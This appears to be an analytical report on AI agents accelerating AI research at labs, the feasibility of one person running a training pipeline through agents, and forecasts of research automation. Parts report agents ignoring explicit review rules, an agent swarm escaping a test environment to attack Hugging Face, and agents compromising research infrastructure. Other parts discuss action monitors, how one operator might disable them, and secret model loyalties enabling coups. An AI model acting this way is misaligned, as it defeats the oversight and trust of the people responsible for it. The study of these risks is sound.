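Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

Suppose people spend six weeks of a ten-week project writing code, fixing it and analysing results, and the other four weeks waiting for training runs. Labour takes 60% of the time. If AI makes that labour four times as fast, it takes one and a half weeks, but the waiting still takes four. The whole project takes five and a half weeks, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. The table shows the same project with the two corrected versions of Anthropic's March figure and with the October figure.

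| Speedup of labour | Weeks of labour | Weeks in total | Speedup of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 3.8 | 7.8 | 1.3x |
| 2.7x | 2.2 | 6.2 | 1.6x |
| 4x | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.8x |
| 12x | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.2x |

Speeding up labour from 4x to 12x saves only one more week. Even if the labour took no time, the project would still take four weeks, a 2.5x speedup. Staff could therefore report large gains in October without the company's progress changing much.

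The result depends heavily on p, the share of project time that labour takes. If labour takes 60% of the time, it has to go six times as fast to double the project's speed. If it takes two thirds, four times as fast is enough. The 60% is invented, and the right value surely differs between a researcher who tests small models on a few chips and one who waits weeks for a large run. The poll alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic's progress should have doubled.

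The 4x figure also overstates the recent change because it compares working with AI to working without it, and Anthropic's staff were already using AI in 2025. If they worked 1.5 times as fast then, as the August 2025 survey suggests, the ten-week project would already have taken eight weeks. Cutting that to five and a half weeks is a speedup of about 1.45x. METR's November estimate also uses an earlier period as its baseline, rather than a world without AI.

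Real projects don't follow the formula exactly. Researchers can work on a second project while they wait for the first one's results, so they may lose less than four weeks to waiting. But if everyone works faster and asks for more training runs, the queue for chips gets longer. One more week of waiting would reduce the 1.8x in the example to about 1.5x. The example also leaves out that agents can shorten the runs by making training code more efficient.

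Parts of the research work itself can also become bottlenecks, as human code review already has at Anthropic. The company also says that working with capable models has produced far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. A researcher who generates four times as many ideas has increased their output, but those ideas improve the models only if somebody picks the right ones and has the chips to test them.

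The September finding may already be out of date, since METR's November estimate was close to a doubling. METR said the staff surveys and interviews were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but hard to interpret. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that the company's forthcoming report will cover where it stands relative to that policy.

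Anthropic's staff almost certainly overstated how much AI was speeding up research, but some of the people most aware of that bias seem to have underestimated the speedup. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

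## What one person would need to run the whole pipeline through agents

A researcher whose agents make her several times as productive still depends on colleagues to prepare the data, keep the cluster running and decide which models to release. A single operator directing all of that work through agents would need agents that can do each stage, enough attention to direct and check them, the knowledge to make the decisions that labs still leave to people, and authority over compute, data and release.

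A person can have one of these without the others. The head of a large lab has the authority but may not know why a serving program gives slightly wrong probabilities. A doctoral student may understand every stage and have excellent agents but can't get ten thousand chips. An engineer with both the knowledge and the chips may run so many agents that she reads almost nothing they produce.

The labs' figures on tokens, spending and running agents are mainly evidence about whether the agents are good enough. The same is true of a small internal poll described by Infobae, in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The preference is clear, but the researchers were choosing whether to do without one colleague while the rest of the company stayed in place.

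Usage figures also give a little evidence about how much attention each agent gets. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher has running at once, so a person with 16 may be talking to only two or three and leaving those to manage the others. Someone who supervised all 16 directly would have at most 30 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The count doesn't measure how much of the work anyone checked.

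### Small teams and known recipes

The number of people a training run needs depends heavily on whether anyone has done it before. In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman asked three of his staff for the smallest team that could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining, estimated about five to ten people. GPT-4.5, the larger model that OpenAI had released two months earlier, had taken hundreds of people.

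Under the question's terms, the team could include anyone at OpenAI and use everything the company had learned and built since GPT-4. Paino answered off the cuff, but he had a precedent in mind. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's standard, with methods from the GPT-4.5 project, and that run had needed far fewer people. The small number came mostly from better software and knowing what works, since coding agents were still weak at the time. Daniel Selsam, another participant, said that knowing someone else has already done something makes it much easier.

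A new frontier model takes away much of that advantage. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same stack (hardware and software) as GPT-4. The run needed more chips than a single cluster had, so the team had to spread it over several clusters and change how the software tracked the run's state.

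During the GPT-4.5 run, engineers also chased several errors that seemed unrelated. They voted on the most likely cause, and hardly anyone picked the right one, a rare bug in the sum function of PyTorch, the open-source library they were using. No training recipe would have covered it. A single operator could ask ten agents to vote instead, but ten copies of one model would probably favour the same causes.

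One person can already run a complete pipeline if the model is small. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that pretrain a chat model on raw text, post-train it, evaluate it and serve it on a web page. The cheapest version takes about four hours and $100 of rented computing, and produces a model roughly comparable with those OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy wrote nearly all of the code by hand because he found that coding agents didn't help, so nanochat doesn't show that one person can run a pipeline through agents.

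Repeating GPT-4 would cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed and price used earlier, that is 14.6 million chip-hours, or 6,750 chips for 90 days, and would cost about $29 million. Following a known recipe removes many of the decisions and some of the surprises, but somebody still has to approve the spending, and the result would be a model at the level of the 2023 frontier.

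### The chance that every task succeeds

At OpenAI's published rates for monitoring training runs, launching them and writing serving code, agents would succeed at one task of each kind about 7% of the time:

0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.07

This calculation only illustrates how low rates compound across stages. The rates describe individual tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and each stage of the pipeline contains many tasks. The calculation also leaves out data preparation and evaluation. Including the 29% rate for building training and evaluation environments would lower the result to 2%.

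Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one task doesn't change the chance of success at the next, but real failures may be correlated. If they were concentrated in the same badly described projects, agents could succeed at all three tasks in up to 25% of projects, the lowest of the three rates. If the failures overlapped as little as possible, every project would have at least one, and agents would succeed at all three tasks in none of them.

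OpenAI's results on longer tasks suggest that multiplying success rates is too pessimistic. Naam estimates from the company's data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. A six-hour task contains about 22 stretches of that length. If each stretch had an independent 20% chance of ruining the task, agents would finish fewer than 1% of six-hour tasks, but in October they finished 35% of OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours. Naam adjusted his estimate for impossible requests and faulty tools, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is much too large for the adjustment to explain. Agents must either repair many of their own mistakes or fail mainly on tasks that are hard throughout.

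An operator can also change the sequence. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that AI can't act with much independence if it is bad at any one task in a chain, and expects people to build new chains from tasks that AI does reliably. For example, someone who used an existing open-source program to serve the model would not need an agent to write one, and removing that task raises the product from 7% to 28%. This works best for a known recipe, because existing programs may not support a new network design.

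### Retries and repairs

Agents can try again. If an agent has a 35% chance of launching a run correctly and makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − 0.35)³ ≈ 0.73

The table applies the same calculation to all three tasks. In the last column, the operator also repairs half the cases where all three attempts fail.

| Task | One attempt | Three attempts | Three attempts and some repairs |
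|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% | 99% | over 99% |
| Launching a training run | 35% | 73% | 86% |
| Writing serving code | 25% | 58% | 79% |
| All three | 7% | 42% | 68% |

One person who fixes half of the remaining failures therefore makes a big difference, even though the agents are no better. The half is an invented figure, but OpenAI's figures show that repairs matter, since more than half of the successful tasks in its group of longest tasks involved at least one human intervention.

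Retries help only when someone notices that an attempt has failed. If the agent or its operator spots only half of the bad launches, three attempts give a correct launch about 50% of the time instead of 73%. In another 46% of cases, the operator unknowingly goes ahead with a faulty run. The filter experiment that trained on old text because of a cache setting would be one of these, since nothing looked wrong and nobody would have retried it.

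The attempts also have to be independent, and attempts by the same agent often aren't. An agent that hasn't been told about the cache will make the same mistake three times. Suppose half of all launches are routine and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half depend on some local fact and succeed 10% of the time. The average is still 35%, but the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is only about 60%. Writing down the local fact for the agent would help more than a fourth attempt.

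A failed attempt at a short trial run uses very little compute, so an operator can let agents make dozens of them, but each failed attempt at the main run may waste hours on thousands of chips. Monitoring is also hard to retry, because an agent that checks the logs again in the morning can't recover the hours lost overnight.

### How much one person can check

Finding what needs repair takes a person's time, as do the repairs themselves. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code then, reviewing all of it at the same speed would now take eight hours. A single operator would be responsible for the code of every stage, with no colleagues to share the reviewing.

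Anthropic's automated reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past website incidents when the company ran it on old code changes. The engineers who wrote the code and the company's other checks had already missed these bugs, so the result shows what the reviewer adds to a process with people in it. A single operator who relied on the reviewer alone would need to know how many of the bugs that people normally catch it would also catch. Users also complain when a public website breaks, but a bug that makes a model slightly worse at mathematics may never cause an incident.

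Anthropic also uses models to monitor its agents, and this monitoring sends very little of their activity to people for review. According to Raj, an online monitor examines every action of the roughly 30,000 agents on the company's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. In a sample of more than a billion decisions from August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Anthropic's monitoring also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, go to people.

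At 20 minutes per transcript, one person could read the 50 cases in about two working days. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 800 people working full time. In this sense, automatic filtering lets one person supervise a very large number of agents, but it also makes that person depend on the ranking. If 60 of the flagged transcripts showed something serious and 45 made it into the top 50, the other 15 would be among the nearly 100,000 transcripts that nobody reads. A person who read 100 of those at random would have about a 1.5% chance of finding even one.

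People at Anthropic see more agent work than the 50 cases, because staff also look at what their own agents produce. The monitoring presumably flags unsafe or unauthorised actions rather than poor research, so it would miss an agent that draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Thousands of employees now catch some of those errors in the course of their own work. One person dividing an eight-hour day equally among 30,000 agents would have less than a second for each. A single pipeline might need far fewer agents, but even 100 would leave under five minutes for each.

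The operator could tell the agents to stop and ask for a check at certain points, but the agents may not comply. AI as Normal Technology reports that agents ignored explicit rules about how often to consult their AI review tools in the open-ended research test where both agents' papers were rejected. It would be safer to build the checks into the software, for instance by having the cluster reject any large job that lacks a signed approval. The operator would then have to read each proposal before signing it, and a tired person facing 40 proposals may sign them without reading them.

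### The decisions left to people

OpenAI says that people still choose what its researchers work on and which findings they follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic similarly says that people are still better at picking problems, telling which results they can believe, and recognising when to abandon an approach. Both companies have an interest in saying that people remain in charge, but agents were weak at the same things in outside tests. The two agents in the open-ended test gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

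At a lab, many specialists divide these decisions among themselves. If an agent reported that a new data mixture had raised a coding score by four points, a data engineer would ask whether test questions had leaked into the new text. Someone who runs evaluations would ask whether the agent had rerun the failed tests, and a pretraining researcher would check that both models had trained on the same number of tokens. A single operator would need to know to ask all three questions, but wouldn't need to be as good as each specialist at their job. Agents could suggest these questions because they are well known, but are less likely to suggest one that depends on something only one person at the company remembers.

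Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If a research group of 200 people spends 5% of its effort on direction, that is the full-time work of ten people. One person running the whole pipeline would have to hand some of those decisions to agents, make them with less thought, or attempt a project that requires fewer of them. Repeating a known recipe requires fewer because other people have already chosen the network size, the data mixture and the order of the training steps.

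Faster agents can add to the work of reviewing results. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several, so someone has several times as many results to judge each week. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers described agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

A person who delegates work to agents can also lose knowledge of it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In a team, a colleague may still understand the broken part. A single operator would have to learn how it works from the agents' logs while the cluster stood idle or kept training on bad data.

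The list of human decisions may get shorter. According to Infobae, the ideas that OpenAI's pretraining researchers developed with Codex were for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, they credited people with every central idea they named. One researcher had come up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The evidence is thin because it rests on a few people's memories, and the researcher still had to recognise that the suggestion was good. A less knowledgeable operator might have ignored it, or accepted bad suggestions as well.

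### Authority over compute, data and release

Better agents help least with the need for authority. A researcher can have agents write a perfect configuration for a main run, but someone else decides who gets the chips. Access to licensed text or users' conversations depends on contracts and privacy rules. Committees and senior staff decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI used this kind of authority in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A researcher with hundreds of capable agents could not have continued those runs. But after the August restrictions on Astra freed up chips, researchers moved most of them to other models. Stopping one project therefore doesn't by itself reduce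 what people can do with agents elsewhere in the lab.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why it matters how many people a project needs. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power had to win over soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse, leak the plan or work badly on purpose. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation. The paper describes several ways this could happen: AI workers could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, developers could give models secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

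Likewise, a lab executive who wanted to train a hidden loyalty into a model would today need people to prepare the data, run the training and keep the result out of the evaluations. Any of them might object or tell a journalist. With agents at every stage, the executive might need only agents that follow instructions and a few people who don't ask questions. The agents might refuse, but the person in charge of their training could also change what they refuse.

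Agents can replace the engineers who write the code, but one person may still need colleagues to grant permission to use a dataset, approve a request for chips or sign off a release. A main run also occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and colleagues whose experiments have to wait will want to know why. These checks seem a strong obstacle for an ordinary employee but are weaker for a chief executive, who can appoint the approvers or change the rules they apply.

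Changing a finished model's behaviour takes much less computing than training one from scratch. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the additional training that turned its base model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. That is about 1% of the chip-hours estimated above for GPT-4, and 1,000 chips could do it in six days. At a lab with a hundred thousand chips or more, a job of that size might look like any other experiment, and rules about who may start a main run would not apply to it.

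Access rights can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI's own agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, so formal permissions may not stop a capable agent. A lab could also hand approval to agents, letting them schedule jobs and review requests for data because people had become too slow. Anthropic's monitor, which examines every action, would restrain a single operator only if that operator couldn't switch it off or rewrite its instructions.

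Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing access to the most capable systems among several parties. Labs could also require two people from different parts of the company to approve any further training of a model close to release, whatever its cost. Outsiders could more easily judge how well such approvals work if labs published how many people must approve a run before it starts and how many of them report to the person who requested it.

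## Forecasts of when one person could run a training pipeline

No forecaster seems to have published a date when one person could run the whole pipeline. Most published forecasts estimate when AI could replace human engineers or researchers entirely. That is a different question, because one person would also need enough attention, knowledge and authority to run the pipeline.

One person could run a training pipeline before it is fully automated, because that person can still steer the agents. Agents that launch a run correctly only half the time can't work alone, but they may be good enough for someone who notices the bad launches and fixes them. A model that can train its successor by itself can presumably also do so with a person watching, so the probability that agents are good enough for a single operator by a given date is at least as high as the probability of full automation by then.

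A lab could have agents capable of running a training pipeline and still require a dozen people to approve a main run, so the chance of a single operator there may be lower than the chance that agents are good enough. As an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance that agents are good enough by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance that a lab with such agents lets one person control the chips, the data and the release. The chance of a single operator at that lab by then is only 7%, so a single operator could come later than full automation. Authority matters much less for a small model, which one person can pay for.

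Several forecasts cover related events. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter issue, gives probabilities for a model that trains its own successor. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI would take over coding, and its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on research. The blogger thezvi responded with his own estimate in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

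| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor with no human involvement | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | Target: March 2028 |
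| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | The same event | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

### A model that trains its successor

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases his forecast on many public benchmarks rather than a mathematical model. He accepts that each benchmark has flaws but thinks the overall trend is clear. On SWE-bench, where AI fixes real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind research papers, it rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in little more than a year.

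He concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering. He is less sure about research because AI hasn't yet produced radically new ideas, so he gives 2027 only a 30% chance. Like Anthropic, he thinks most progress comes from scaling up a system and fixing what breaks. If so, agents without much creativity could still improve themselves, though more slowly.

Clark didn't expect the event in 2026, so his figures imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, there is about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points). If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental weakness that people will have to solve. That could take many years, so his forecast doesn't imply that the event would then be likely in 2029.

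The event Clark forecasts requires more of agents than a pipeline run by one person would, because it allows no human intervention. Clark also thinks a model below the frontier could train its successor from start to finish, as a proof of concept, within a year or two of May 2026. One person could probably direct such a project before a model could complete it alone, and could do so outside a lab.

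PostTrainBench, one of the benchmarks Clark cites, tests part of that job. An agent is given a small open model and must train it to score well on one benchmark. By April 2026, the best agents' models averaged 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the model developers' own post-trained versions. The developers had a broader goal, since they were building general-purpose assistants, but they presumably used far more compute. The top agents ran on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, so current agents would probably do better.

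### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI first stated its target on a livestream in autumn 2025. The Information reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected AI to be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI now says it has met the first milestone and is making "strong progress" towards the second.

OpenAI gives no probability of meeting its second target, an automated researcher, in March 2028, and its September report doesn't specify how often that researcher would have to succeed. The company's definition of a research intern didn't include a success rate either. OpenAI could therefore announce in March 2028 that it had met the second target while its agents still failed at many tasks.

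An automated researcher of this kind would not be enough for one person to run a training pipeline. It would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but the pipeline also needs data, working clusters and release decisions. Its usefulness would depend on how much supervision it needed. One person could supervise about eight automated researchers if each took an hour of their time a day, but only one if it needed constant attention.

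OpenAI may also choose not to meet the date. It says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

### AI Futures' forecasts of coding and research

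In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his forward by a similar amount. Both forecasts are for the point at which a company would give up all of its software engineers to keep AI. OpenAI's staff later said they would give up 40% of their team to keep it.

Reaching this milestone would give a single operator most of the code she needs, but someone would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. The definition also requires only that losing the AI would be worse than losing the engineers, so the AI might not work well without them.

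Much of the April change in Kokotajlo's forecast came from METR's time horizons. He had assumed that automated coding would require an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. He shortened the task length to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Reaching that length takes about 1.6 fewer doublings (log₂ 3), which brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double every four months, as he now estimates.

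A simple extrapolation still doesn't reach a time horizon of one working year by mid-2028. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about four hours at 80% success in early 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching it would take nine more doublings, until early 2029. Kokotajlo's median presumably allows for growth to speed up.

By August the group wanted a second method, because it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) turned to uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extend that trend. Anthropic's staff reported uplift of 4x in March and 12x in October, though in two rather different polls. On those figures, (uplift − 1) grows from 3 to 11, which is nearly two doublings in seven months.

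If staff always exaggerate to the same degree, the forecast changes little. For example, if the true value of (uplift − 1) is always half the reported one, it is one doubling behind, and the forecast moves about four months later. But staff may exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic. The estimated doubling time would then be too short, and the error would grow the further ahead anyone extended the trend.

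The new method made AI Futures' dates only slightly earlier. In August, Kokotajlo still saw a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. METR's November report led to earlier forecasts. In the November update, all the forecasters expect such AI to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

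These forecast dates come from several methods. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run, and ECI stands for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Method | Date for AI that could replace researchers |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
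| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date needs the most caution. The group's model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions. METR's estimate implies that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November, but even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the fastest of the group's, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures showed so large a speedup. The group kept only those futures and took their median. When a model gives such a low probability to something that happens, the model may be wrong, and then the remaining futures may be a poor guide too. The group says it isn't certain where the model went wrong. It published quickly and warns of possible errors, though it doubts that any would overturn the main conclusion.

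Several of the methods also rely on the same evidence (METR's estimate, or Anthropic's staff polls or automation index), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be.

Anthropic's automation index comes closest to measuring what a single operator needs from agents. The share of work at AL4, where Claude leads and a person supervises, rose by about 25 percentage points from February to August 2026. At that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2028. It could take longer, because the last tasks are probably the hardest and the rise so far may come partly from work that was already just below AL4. AI Futures uses the same index to forecast a more demanding event and gets a slightly earlier date, presumably because it fits a steeper curve.

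If a company could do without human researchers, its agents would be more capable than a single operator needs, at least for research. People might still be useful there, since the definition compares AI alone with people who have no AI, and a team with both could do better than either.

AI Futures has changed its forecasts a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%. In November they estimated that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The comparisons measure different things, but the forecasts moved by more than a year in under three months.

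Other forecasters have also been surprised. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would most likely require a trend-breaking breakthrough. thezvi agrees with the direction of the latest changes but thinks some people are overreacting. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if no AI came close to being able to replace researchers by the end of 2028.

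### Whether the gains compound

The 2027 forecasts depend heavily on what happens after the first speedup. Better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models, but each advance may also be harder than the one before. A simple formula shows how these effects compete:

time for the next advance = time for the last advance × d ÷ g

Here d is the amount of research the next advance needs relative to the last one, and g is the speed of research after the last advance relative to before it. Suppose the last advance took 12 months and doubled the speed of research (g = 2). If the next advance needs 1.5 times as much research (d = 1.5), it takes nine months. If it needs 2.5 times as much (d = 2.5), it takes 15 months. Progress at Anthropic could therefore have doubled in speed without starting a process that keeps accelerating.

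Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in its investigation of Anthropic and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Such extrapolations depend heavily on the shape of the curve. In one version of its forecast, AI Futures assumed that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The part added by AI would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, progress will be about 9.6 times as fast by November 2027. If it grows by 0.5 every six months instead, progress will be 2.7 times as fast. Two data points aren't enough to tell which kind of growth is occurring.

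They may not show any growth. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's models were improving only 1.3 times as fast as before. If 80% of that increase came from AI, AI would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, almost the same as the figure for May.

METR found no sign of obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its understanding of these obstacles several times during the investigation and has no confidence in the conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the report that matters most for judging whether advances are getting harder.

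Evidence from OpenAI suggests that compounding has been weak so far, since its models' rate of improvement has risen far less than its agents' running time. The effect of the extra agent work could still come later, because a training method tested in September won't appear in a finished model for months.

### Naam's reading of OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's November figures show that agents' success without help on real research tasks of two to eight hours at least doubled between March and October. For tasks of that length, the figures don't support the September reading in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that OpenAI's chart of success on real research tasks was flat. Naam's November essay makes the narrower claim that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based charts predict.

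The doubling and the slow growth can both be real. The table is based on fitting the kind of curve METR uses for time horizons to OpenAI's two published groups. The fit treats the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
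| Estimated task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Estimated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as in AI Futures' estimates for METR's benchmark. At the rate in the last row, the task length at 80% success would double in about a year and a half. Agents had become much more likely to finish a long task, but on this estimate they still failed at many short ones.

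The last row is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extends the curve far below two hours. If the March success rate for the longest tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the estimated task length at 80% success would have been under six minutes in March and nearly three times as long by October. Naam's estimate is probably better because he worked from OpenAI's more detailed charts. OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over applies to both estimates.

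Naam's other main finding is that benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times too long for OpenAI. That gap is about five doublings, so it would delay the forecast dates by only about 20 months if task lengths double every four months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. His argument against an early date therefore depends on real-world task lengths growing more slowly than benchmark task lengths, and he has only a few months of data on that.

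Slow growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete at 80% success also weakens the forecasts of full automation more than it weakens the case that one person could run a training pipeline early. That person can repair the agents' failures if she has time to look for them.

### The forecasters' ties and a possible slowdown

Several of the people who expect rapid progress work for frontier AI labs. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Pachocki runs research at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November that AI could be in a position to take over within six to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that he was speaking in a personal capacity and that most people who worry about such risks expect them to be years away.

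Insiders may know about unreleased models, but their companies also benefit when investors expect fast progress. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, according to Cotra. Companies can face legal consequences for misleading investors in such filings, which is a reason to take the statement seriously, but they also list many risks there that never materialise.

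METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes further than Anthropic about the recent past. It says it is plausible that models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

AI Futures, Naam and thezvi work outside the labs but rely on what labs choose to publish. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic, because METR needs the company's cooperation. The people who make these forecasts also influence each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article, and Cotra is married to Christiano. When several of these forecasters change their dates at once, they are often reacting to the same report.

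A deliberate slowdown could make the 2027 dates wrong even if the technical forecasts are right. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A slowdown would mainly delay new frontier models. It might do little to stop one person from repeating an older training recipe with existing agents, especially if chips reserved for the largest runs became available for smaller ones, as happened at OpenAI in August.
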